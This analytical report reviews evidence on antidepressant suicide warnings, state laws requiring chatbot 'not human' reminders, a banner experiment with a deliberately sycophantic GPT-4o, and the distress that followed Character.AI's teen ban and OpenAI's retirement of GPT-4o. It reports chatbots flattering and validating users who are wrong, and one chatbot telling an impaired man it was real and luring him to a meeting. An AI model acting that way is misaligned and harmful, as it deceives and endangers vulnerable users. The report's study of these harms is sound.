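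The first US advisories came out in 2003, so the fear could have begun before the boxed warning, but that would not make the fall in treatment any earlier. Gibbons and colleagues acknowledged that prescriptions had fallen only slightly in 2004. They suggested that some of the most vulnerable young people might have gone untreated, but had no data on which patients those were.

The next year's figures did not follow the 2007 study's prediction either. *SSRI Prescriptions and the Rate of Suicide*, a letter replying to the study, compares suicides in 2004 with preliminary figures for 2005, when prescriptions fell. Suicides fell from 4,316 to 4,139 among people aged 15 to 24, and from 285 to 270 among those aged 5 to 14. Preliminary counts had been 2% to 3% too low in earlier years. Correcting for this would turn the reported fall for all ages into a slight rise, but suicides among the young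 would still be slightly down.

Longer periods and other countries give no consistent pattern:

| Place and period | Antidepressant use among the young | Youth suicide |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2003 | Up 91% | Down 33% |
| Netherlands, 1998–2003 | Up 120% | Down 31% |
| Netherlands, 2003–2005 | Down 22% | Up 49% |
| United States, 2004–2005 | Down | Slightly down |
| Australia, 2008–2018 | Up about 66% | Up about 49% |

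The first three rows suggest that antidepressants prevent suicide, and the last two suggest that they don't, or even that they cause it. Someone could support either view by choosing the period. The Dutch figures are also based on few deaths, so they vary a lot from year to year. Spielmans and colleagues note that in 2006 Dutch prescriptions rose and youth suicides fell. They count this against Gibbons and colleagues, but it is what we would expect if treatment prevents suicide.

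Whitely and colleagues think the Australian figures fit the FDA's warning better than the claim that antidepressants protect young people. Intentional poisonings among people aged 5 to 19 also rose by 98% in New South Wales and Victoria between 2006 and 2016. But an increase in depression among young people would raise both prescriptions and suicides even if the drugs saved lives, which is confounding by indication across a whole country. Part of the 66% rise in dispensing may also be an artefact, because the data included cheap prescriptions only from 2011–12. Whitely and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of any one factor, but their data weaken the claim that more prescribing reliably brings fewer suicides.

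Local studies have similar problems. In the Canadian province of Manitoba, youth suicides rose significantly after the warnings. Spielmans and colleagues reply that Indigenous young people made up a disproportionate share of the deaths and had probably seldom taken antidepressants beforehand. In Sweden, Isacsson and Ahlner studied 845 suicides among people aged 10 to 19 and concluded that the warning may have left some suicidal young people untreated. Only 20% of those who died had a recent antidepressant prescription. That is consistent with undertreatment, but nobody can tell whether the warning was responsible without knowing how many of the others were depressed or had been offered treatment.

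In national trends, the people who lost treatment may not be the people who died. Studies of individual patients avoid this problem, but their results conflict. Spielmans and colleagues cite case-control studies, which compare people who attempted or died by suicide with people who did not. These found a higher risk among young people on antidepressants, even after some adjustment for other differences. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, reviews 13 studies, most of them patient-level, and sees a protective effect in adults and no increase in completed suicides among younger people. In the studies without randomisation, confounding by indication could make the drugs look more dangerous than they are.

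Lu and colleagues examined other explanations for the rise in deaths, including drug use, recessions, smartphones and unintentional injuries. They still blamed the warnings for the initial increase, but accepted that other factors may have contributed to the continuing rise of the last decade. The Cato Institute goes further, treating the tripling of the suicide rate among children aged 10 to 14 since 2001–2005 as a sign that the warning is causing deaths. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence on treatment. If young people were dying because they had lost antidepressants, the excess deaths should have fallen once prescribing recovered, around 2009, but they rose.

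Soumerai answers such doubts in a statement quoted by Patient Care Online (2024), saying that 14 years of strong research document sudden and simultaneous effects too consistently for coincidence. Agreement between studies makes errors in any one dataset less likely to matter. But studies of the same warnings in the same years are open to the same alternative explanations, so finding the same pattern 11 times does not rule those out.

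The third link also depends on an assumption that the trials did not test. A fall in prescribing would increase suicides only if the drugs, or the care that comes with them, prevent more deaths in ordinary practice than they cause. That could be true despite the extra suicidality in the trials, but the evidence that the warning increased deaths is too weak to establish it.

### The label and the news

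Even if the events of 2003 to 2007 caused deaths, the boxed warning may not have been responsible. Newspapers and television covered each advisory and hearing, and many parents probably heard about the risk there before they saw a label. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA also required the warning in television and print advertisements from January 2005. An interrupted time series measures the combined effect of the advisories, the news coverage, the label and the advertisements.

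Removing the boxed warning could increase treatment if the box itself puts doctors off, but if news coverage 20 years ago caused most of the harm, removing the box would not undo it. The temporary changes in the Netherlands and the UK suggest that news coverage was important. Both Italian patients found alarming material online years after the headlines, which suggests that the fear can outlast the coverage.

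### Calls to soften the US warning

Soumerai wants the FDA to move the risk from the boxed warning to the label's ordinary warnings. "At the very least, take them out of the box," he said in Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings*. Fornaro and colleagues would remove the boxed warning at least for adults. The Cato Institute wants the FDA to remove it from all antidepressants and, if necessary, mention the risk elsewhere on the label. Cato bases part of its argument on the incorrect claim that the data before the FDA's advisers in 2004 were not statistically significant. The doubled risk in the pooled trials was statistically significant.

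The FDA has defended the warning, saying that its purpose is often misunderstood and that it does not mean antidepressants are harmful in general. Not all political pressure is for softening it. Pies reports that the US health secretary told Congress, incorrectly, that the boxed warning on SSRIs also covers homicidal behaviour.

In 2016 the FDA removed a related boxed warning, about psychiatric side effects, from bupropion, an antidepressant that people also take to stop smoking. A large trial had found no increase in serious psychiatric problems compared with placebo or nicotine replacement. The FDA kept the warning about suicidality in young people. No comparable trial has overturned the evidence for that warning, and the case for removing it relies mostly on population trends.

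### The UK adds a warning

The UK moved in the opposite direction on October 15, 2026, when MHRA (2026) announced a new boxed warning in the leaflets that come with antidepressants and a patient card that it expects companies to put in or on the medicine box. A leaflet for doctors to give patients when they first discuss antidepressants will follow in 2027. The agency's chief safety officer, Alison Cave, said the aim was to make existing warnings clearer and more prominent and "not to discourage use".

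Families and patients prompted the review because they doubted that the existing leaflets explained the risk well enough. According to MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026), an expert group met between May 2024 and July 2025 to consider their views and research published since 2019. A focus group of patients then helped finalise the wording.

That wording addresses several ways a warning could backfire. The card begins by telling patients that the medicine is effective but can take time to work. Both the card and the leaflet warn against stopping suddenly and ask patients to tell someone they trust and have that person read the leaflet. This gives a specific person the job of noticing a change, whereas the American warning left monitoring largely to doctors and families without ensuring that anyone did it.

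The leaflet's most questionable statement is that the risk applies to people of all ages. It says that the risk is highest in adults under 25, but the FDA's trials found no overall increase in suicidality above that age and a decrease among the oldest patients. MHRA's *Antidepressants* itself says there is no evidence that SSRIs and similar drugs increase suicide risk in the general adult population. The statement may still be true, because an average can hide a few people who react badly. But an older patient could easily conclude that the drug is as likely to harm them as it is to harm a 20-year-old, and the leaflet gives no figures that would correct this.

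### Why the experts disagree

The American reviewers and the UK's experts reached opposite conclusions partly because they asked different questions. Soumerai and colleagues asked whether the warning had left young people better or worse off overall. The UK group asked whether patients and families were getting adequate information about a risk that regulators already accepted. A warning could inform families adequately and still leave young people worse off overall.

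They also relied on different kinds of evidence, each incomplete in its own way. Parents whose child died soon after starting an antidepressant can tell a committee what the leaflet didn't explain, but when a child died untreated because a warning put the doctor off prescribing, the parents may never know. Population data can include both kinds of death but cannot show which deaths a warning caused or prevented.

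The two sides also differ over what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Soumerai and Lu would soften the warning because it may be causing deaths and nobody has shown that it prevents any. The MHRA starts from the patient's need for clear information when choosing a treatment, so it would improve a poor warning. The existing studies justify careful wording and close measurement of the effects. They do not show that removing the American box would save lives, or that the British one will.

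The MHRA plans to study the effects of its changes using the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of patient records from UK family doctors. It could then see whether patients stop treatment or have more follow-up appointments, which American researchers often had to infer from insurance data. Marshall (2026), in *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings*, reports that pharmacies may stock the card before it becomes widely available in medicine packs. If some areas get the card months before others, researchers could compare them over the same period, when both have seen the same news. If the MHRA also chose the early areas at random, this would be a controlled comparison, which nobody arranged in 2004.

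## Warning labels and reminders on chatbots

Twelve US states have passed laws requiring companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are not talking to a human. Treatment fell after the FDA's antidepressant warning, so warnings can change what people do, but chatbot notices may be too weak to have even that effect. In a large experiment, people who read that a chatbot was AI gave much the same answers afterwards as people who saw no notice. Those who read that it might wrongly agree with them trusted it slightly less, but were about as sure as everyone else that they were in the right. Two researchers fear that regular reminders upset lonely users, but nobody has tested this.

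### What the laws require

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose ones, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could mistake it for one
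- keep and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, which must include referring the user to a crisis service
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- report every year, from July 1, 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services

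In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, which changes the rules for minors. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's requirement for a reminder every three hours. From July 1, 2027, operators must instead give minors usage reminders and repeat the AI notice "periodically" in long conversations. Operators that do not determine their users' ages must treat everyone as a minor, so some adults will get these notices too. Because the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and does not delay the deletion, the duty to remind minors seems to lapse for six months.

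New York's law covers adults as well. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), operators must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The state can fine operators up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

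Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 laws require both an AI disclosure and a suicide protocol. The intervals between reminders differ, as Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, show:

| Who gets reminders | In force | Starting in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, every three hours | New York | Colorado, Iowa, Rhode Island |
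| Everyone every three hours, and minors every hour | None | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
| Minors only, every hour | Hawaii | None |
| Minors only, every three hours | California | Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |

Congress has not agreed on a national rule. The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, which would require a reminder for all users every three hours. A Senate committee then advanced rival proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, but it does not require regular reminders.

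### Three ways a label can fail

Some people never notice a warning label, while others read and believe it but don't change their behavior. Either way the harm continues, and legislators may wrongly think they have dealt with it.

A label may also deter people who benefit from the product, as the antidepressant warning probably did. A chatbot label could drive away a lonely person the chatbot was helping. It could also make someone stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, so the chatbot never refers them to a crisis service.

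Finally, a label may distress people even if they keep using the product. For example, someone who confides only in a chatbot may not want to be reminded every three hours that it is a machine.

These failures need opposite remedies. Making a label larger, blunter or more frequent can make it harder to ignore, but could also deter or distress more people. A label can also fail in different ways for different users, so an average effect of zero does not show that it is harmless.

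### An experiment with three banners

The best evidence on chatbot labels comes from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed results from 2,610. Each participant had been in a real conflict similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business.

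Participants discussed their conflict with a chatbot over eight turns. It was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no banner or one of three, which stayed above the conversation throughout:

- The AI banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner said that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
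- The impact banner repeated the sycophancy warning and said that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they thought they had been in the right in the conflict, and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table gives each banner's effect on the last two ratings compared with no banner, in standard deviations with 95% intervals.

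| Outcome | AI banner | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Rating of its responses | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.14 |
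| Feeling understood and cared for | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the largest of these effects is small. A fall of 0.18 means that about 57% of the people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot's morals more than the average person who saw the sycophancy banner did, where 50% would mean no difference. But at least some participants must have read the stronger banners, or their ratings would not have changed.

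The results for the conflict itself are less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 as the smallest improvement that would matter, and decided to call a banner ineffective only if the interval excluded an improvement that large. By that standard, the impact banner counts as ineffective for willingness to make amends, where the largest plausible improvement is 0.09. Neither of the stronger banners counts as ineffective for belief in being right, where the improvement could be as large as 0.19 or 0.20.

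The apparent gap between what people thought of the chatbot and how far it influenced them may also be partly due to chance. The impact banner reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and belief in being right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, but only the first was statistically significant. The study had about 650 people per banner and would have needed about 1,900 to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably.

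The experiment had no group that talked to a non-sycophantic chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had already shown that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict, but without such a group, the experiment couldn't measure how strong that effect was this time or how much of it a perfect label could have removed.

### Why believing a warning may not be enough

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while sycophancy works by making them feel understood and cared for. This explanation fits the results best, because none of the banners changed that feeling. It also fits Chan and Sengupta's earlier finding that flattery can influence people even when they know it is insincere. But the experiment did not test whether people became surer of themselves because they felt understood.

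Alternatively, people may have thought the warning applied to others. Health researchers have found that people act on a risk when they feel personally susceptible to it, and people readily accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects themselves. A researcher could test this explanation by showing users a reply in which the chatbot had just agreed with one of their own mistakes.

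The researchers also suggest that a label may make people feel they understand how the chatbot works, and so rely on it more. They cite studies in which a false sense of understanding had this effect, but their own results give the idea little support. The stronger banners reduced trust and, if anything, made people slightly less sure that they were right.

Labels seem to work better on false news. Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' warnings were effective even among people who distrust fact-checkers. Each label concerns one claim about the outside world, so readers only have to doubt that claim. A banner about sycophancy describes a general tendency, so users have to work out which replies are flattery, and they are badly placed to judge because the replies are about their own conduct. Warnings on particular replies might therefore work better than a permanent banner, but the developer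 would need a reliable way to detect sycophancy, and could then use it to correct those replies instead.

Other experiments with AI suggest that general warnings have limited effects. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. They also cite Puppart and Aru, who found that a short lesson about AI did not stop people from relying on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

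Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that messages written by AI could make people feel heard, but less so when the messages were labelled as AI. The label probably matters most to people who would otherwise have thought a person wrote the message. Participants in the banner experiment presumably already knew they were talking to a chatbot, as most users of companion apps do.

### Who the experiment leaves out

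The participants were paid adults, 60% of them between 25 and 44, and each had one short conversation. The researchers did not select people who were lonely, delusional or dependent on a chatbot. If 1% of the participants were vulnerable in one of these ways, that would be about 26 people, or six or seven for each banner, far too few to show how they reacted. The researchers also did not measure whether the banners upset anyone.

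The laws also require reminders rather than the permanent banner that the researchers tested. A reminder can interrupt users, who can easily stop noticing a banner. California's reminder also tells minors to take a break, which could help by ending a long session even if the information has no effect. No participant talked for the three hours that would trigger a reminder. OpenAI's figures suggest that few teenagers do, but those few may be the ones most at risk.

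### The argument that reminders do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media respectively, published an opinion paper in February 2026 called *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. They argue that reminders may fail to prevent emotional dependence and could make some users worse off. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper, and Campos-Castillo explains the argument at more length in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*. Some of their claims have research behind them, but the claims about harm are predictions:

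| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People in relationships with chatbots know that they are not human, and become attached anyway | Several studies |
| People confide in chatbots partly because a chatbot will not judge them | Research on users |
| Confiding in someone strengthens attachment | Decades of research |
| Some users feel supported but also sad that their companion is artificial | Recent research |
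| Reminders encourage people to confide more and become more dependent | Inference |
| Reminders make isolated people feel more alone | Inference |
| Reminders could lead someone to attempt suicide in order to "join" the chatbot | Conjecture from individual deaths |

There is fairly strong evidence that reminding users a chatbot is not human may not prevent them from becoming attached to it. If users already know this and become attached anyway, repeating it is unlikely to stop them.

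The same evidence makes it harder to argue that reminders increase attachment. Users who already know they are talking to software learn nothing from a reminder, so it can make them confide more only by bringing that fact to mind at the right moment. This is possible, since some users in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* said they valued having somewhere to talk without being judged or burdening their friends, and *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that human-like features sometimes make people disclose less to a counselling chatbot. But neither source shows what happens when a notice interrupts a conversation. Confiding more is also not always harmful, because a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis service only if they reveal they are in danger.

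The claim that reminders cause distress is more plausible. Laestadius says that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". Trigger warnings, which tell people that upsetting material is coming, are partly comparable. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet found that these warnings made people more anxious beforehand but did not make the material less upsetting. A notice can therefore cause some distress without doing any good. Reminders might upset people more than trigger warnings do, because they concern a relationship the person values. They might also upset people less, because they repeat something the person already knows.

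The suicide claim has the weakest support. One young person who died had written in a final message about wanting to join the chatbot. Two teenagers who talked regularly to chatbots before they died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that outside stress and mental illness could explain both the chatbot use and the wish to shift. These cases don't show that a reminder contributed to a death, but they are a good reason to test reminders carefully on people at risk, and perhaps to avoid sending one in the middle of a crisis.

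The wording probably matters too. According to Higley's interview, New York's notice states that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but those words come from an earlier bill. The law as passed only requires the notice to state that the user is not communicating with a human, which is less likely to hurt someone who believes the chatbot cares about them.

### The case for reminders

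Some users do not understand what they are talking to. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, describes a cognitively impaired man who was invited to an apartment in New York by a chatbot that had told him it was real. He died after a fall on his way to meet it. Nobody can know whether a reminder would have stopped him, but it would have contradicted the chatbot's claim to be real. Studies of users who knowingly form relationships with chatbots do not include people like him.

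Users who know that a chatbot is software may still misjudge what it can do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes concerns that simulated empathy leads people to overestimate a chatbot's ability to provide therapy. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not realise that a chatbot cannot care for them in an emergency. A notice that the chatbot is not a therapist and cannot send help would be more useful than a notice that it is not human, which does not directly address these misunderstandings.

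The same problem arises with delusions. Many of the delusions reported to the Human Line Project involved a belief that the AI was conscious. "This chatbot is AI" does not contradict that belief. The sentence about emotion in New York's earlier bill would have come closer to contradicting it, but it is also the most likely to sadden lonely users, so the wording that best protects people with delusions may be the worst for lonely people.

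Supporters can also argue that dependence is a harm and that reminders place almost no burden on users or developers. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 users of Replika, a companion app, in which people who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. If reminders reduced dependence even slightly, the benefit across millions of users could be large. But the small burden is a good argument only if reminders do not seriously harm a small group of users, and nobody has checked whether they do.

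### Changing the chatbot instead

Ibrahim and colleagues think developers should concentrate on reducing the sycophancy itself. When a user describes a conflict, a chatbot could describe the other person's point of view, or ask questions that help the user think the conflict through before it takes their side. This would protect people who ignore labels, without reminding lonely people that they are talking to a machine.

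Legislators are starting to take this approach for minors. From January 1, 2027, a New York law will ban companion chatbots from flattering users under 18 or suggesting to them that the chatbot has emotions, according to the Associated Press article *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026). From July, Adam's Law will require operators to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and against claims that a chatbot is conscious. Gluck, who helps run the legislation tracker, told the Associated Press that parts of New York's law are so broad that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and narrowly targeted safeguards to general restrictions on content. A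 developer could comply with a vague ban by making the chatbot cold or evasive, which might deter the same users as a badly worded label.

### How to test a reminder

The laws will produce little evidence about whether reminders work. California's annual reports will count referrals to crisis services, but a fall in referrals could mean that fewer users were suicidal or that fewer were willing to say so. Adam's Law requires operators to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but not whether a reminder helps or upsets anyone.

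A developer could learn more by randomly varying the wording and timing of reminders. To distinguish the three kinds of failure, it would need to measure at least these outcomes:

| Failure | What to measure |
|---|---|
| People ignore the reminder | Whether they remember it, end the session sooner or rely less on the chatbot |
| It deters people who benefit | Whether they stop using the chatbot or disclosing distress, and whether they find other support |
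| It distresses them | Loneliness, mood and suicidal thoughts soon afterwards and some weeks later |

The developer would also need to recruit vulnerable people deliberately. Suppose a reminder worsens loneliness by 0.15 standard deviations among the 1% of users who are most isolated and has no effect on anyone else. A study of isolated people would need about 700 people in each group to detect this. A study of all users that did not identify the isolated ones would need about 7 million in each group, because the overall average would change by only 0.0015 standard deviations. The study of isolated people would need safeguards, since it would expose people at risk to a reminder that might upset them.

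Differences between states could provide some evidence without a new experiment. Researchers could compare minors in Washington, who will get hourly reminders, with minors in Idaho, who will get them every three hours. If California's requirement lapses in January, they could also see whether anything changes when reminders for minors stop and then resume in July. Both comparisons will work only if operators do only what each state requires, rather than showing the same reminders to everyone in the country.

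## Cutting off access to chatbots and companion characters

A warning lets people keep using a chatbot, but in 2025 two companies went further and restricted access. Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model that some users regarded as a friend. After changes like these, Reddit posts expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts became slightly more common. Nobody has measured how much harm the restrictions prevented, so it isn't clear whether they did more harm than good.

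### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people talk to more than 10 million user-created characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). On October 29, 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they made up about 10% of its 20 million users, or about 2 million people. The company was facing several lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. It said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

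Character.AI gave teenagers 27 days' notice before banning them from talking to its chatbots. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company limited them to two hours of chat a day in the meantime and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Some heavy users also got short grace periods, according to Particle's *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided ‘Stories’ Experience*.

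Afterwards, teenagers could still read their old chats, make videos and play Stories, a game in which they choose how a plot develops. But the chief executive acknowledged that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on features other than chat, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reports that the company also apologised to teenagers and arranged for two outside services, Koko and ThroughLine, to help those at risk find support.

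There are no figures on where the teenagers went. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and smaller developers trying to recruit them. On Seewa.AI, a small platform it investigated, about a third of the photos users uploaded had been tagged as "intimate". Other teenagers probably stayed on Character.AI by lying about their age, which *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes as easy.

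### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days by then. Users protested, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Willison records that all paying users had the model back by August 12, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back.

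On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It offered newer models as substitutes, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI retired one of these, GPT-5.1, on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so anyone who had switched to it had to switch again within a month. Software developers could still use a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew the later version that ChatGPT had used.

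OpenAI said that most use had already shifted to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the affected group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also seems to count free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI has not said how many of the people who still chose GPT-4o stayed with ChatGPT after losing access to it.

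Some users who lost access to GPT-4o had used it as a tool, and others as a companion. OpenAI says that people wanted the model partly for creative work. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai quotes a user whose companion, Rui, existed only on GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that people also objected to how OpenAI had made its decisions and doubted that the new models were adequate replacements.

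Distress was greatest among people who were already attached to their chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research comparing users' reactions to ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 and Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023. Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users and used more language suggesting poor mental health. On both apps, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. In a related survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand or car, but less than a pet.

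### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compiles 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion, and looks for a general pattern among them. The cases range from complete shutdowns to caps on messages.

They could model the 19 of these events that had a clear date and an active Reddit community. For each, they collected the posts and comments in the platform's forums from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, about 7.1 million in all. They used software trained on mental health forums to classify whether each post or comment expressed anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness. To score grief, they used a word list that measured how emotionally intense and how positive the language was.

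Do and colleagues then fitted an interrupted time series model to the daily results. They used three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and the voice assistant Alexa, to account for changes across Reddit. They also analysed all 19 events together, shrinking noisy estimates towards the average.

| Outcome | Immediate rise after an average disruption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of suicidal expression | 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
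| Odds of anxiety | 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Odds of stress | 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Intensity of grief | 0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.58 |

These changes are small. If the software had labelled 5% of posts as suicidal before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 5.5%. Depression and loneliness showed no clear average change.

The study provides little evidence about how long the rises lasted. Stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend, and at that rate the rise would disappear in about 15 days, just after the data end. Do and colleagues found no clear decline in anxiety or suicidal expression within the two weeks.

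They also scored each event on four features that a company could assess before making a change:

| Feature of the change | Events with it, of 30 | Extra immediate rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| It removes something that sustained the relationship | 22 | Suicidal expression 46%, loneliness 35%, stress 12%, depression 10% |
| The company offers no practical help, such as a way to export chats | 22 | Loneliness 49%, depression 8% |
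| The company gives no adequate notice or explanation | 20 | None |
| It directly affects a vulnerable group, such as children | 9 | None |

When companies offered no help, the extra loneliness faded by about 3.8% a day, so it would have disappeared in roughly ten days. When companies gave inadequate notice, depression seemed to grow by about 1.4% a day, but the interval for that estimate includes zero.

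### How far to trust the results

The way Do and colleagues chose events probably exaggerates the average effect. Unless a change cut people off completely, they included it only if users had visibly objected, so changes that upset nobody are missing. The comparison between severe and mild changes is less affected, because including only mild changes that drew complaints should make mild changes look worse and so narrow the gap.

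The estimates are also imprecise. Do and colleagues kept a result if they were sufficiently confident of its direction, even if its interval included zero. Of the 22 effects they report, only seven have intervals that exclude zero. With 19 events, finding no effect of notice or vulnerability is weak evidence that these features don't matter.

Posts are not clinical outcomes, and the software may misread them. Its reported accuracy was about 90%, so if suicidal posts are rare, most of the posts it flags as suicidal will be false alarms. It looks for words and short phrases, and people who lose a companion often describe the loss as a death, so it might count a post accusing a company of killing a character as suicidal. This error would be most common after changes that removed a companion, which is when the study found the largest rise. A shutdown may also bring upset users to a forum while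 contented ones stay silent, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's health had changed.

The single start date works poorly for a phased restriction like Character.AI's. If the analyst counts the 14 days from the announcement, the period ends before teenagers lose access. Counting from November 25 instead treats the preceding weeks of shrinking limits as part of the normal baseline. Either choice could miss some of the distress.

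Most importantly, the study cannot count harm that a restriction prevented. A teenager who sleeps better after losing access may stop posting. The average also doesn't estimate the effect of safety measures, because companies had safety or legal reasons for only half of the 30 changes. One of the changes was the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was itself a hazard.

### Sudden endings and gradual ones

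Many teenagers seem to object less to limits than to losing access all at once. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some users wanted platforms to block sexual material and set sensible limits for minors, but thought a complete ban ignored the comfort and creativity they got from the apps. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. One had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. The posts reflect only the views of people who write about chatbots on Reddit, and nobody verified their ages.

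Journalists who spoke to teenagers heard similar distress. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes 13-year-old Olga Lopez, who said she was "losing the memories I had with these bots". Parents may not realise what their children have lost. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) found that in Reddit forums for teenagers, 27% of posts about AI companions mentioned emotional support as a benefit, compared with 5% in forums for parents.

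KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a Berkeley bioethics professor feared the ban could lead some children to harm themselves and asked California to issue a public warning. The death of the boy in Florida shows why this risk is hard to judge, because people can cite it as evidence both that access was dangerous and that losing access was dangerous. His mother had taken away his phone as a punishment, and he became despondent, which she later saw as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. But Nolan reports that he died minutes after exchanging messages with a Character.AI chatbot.

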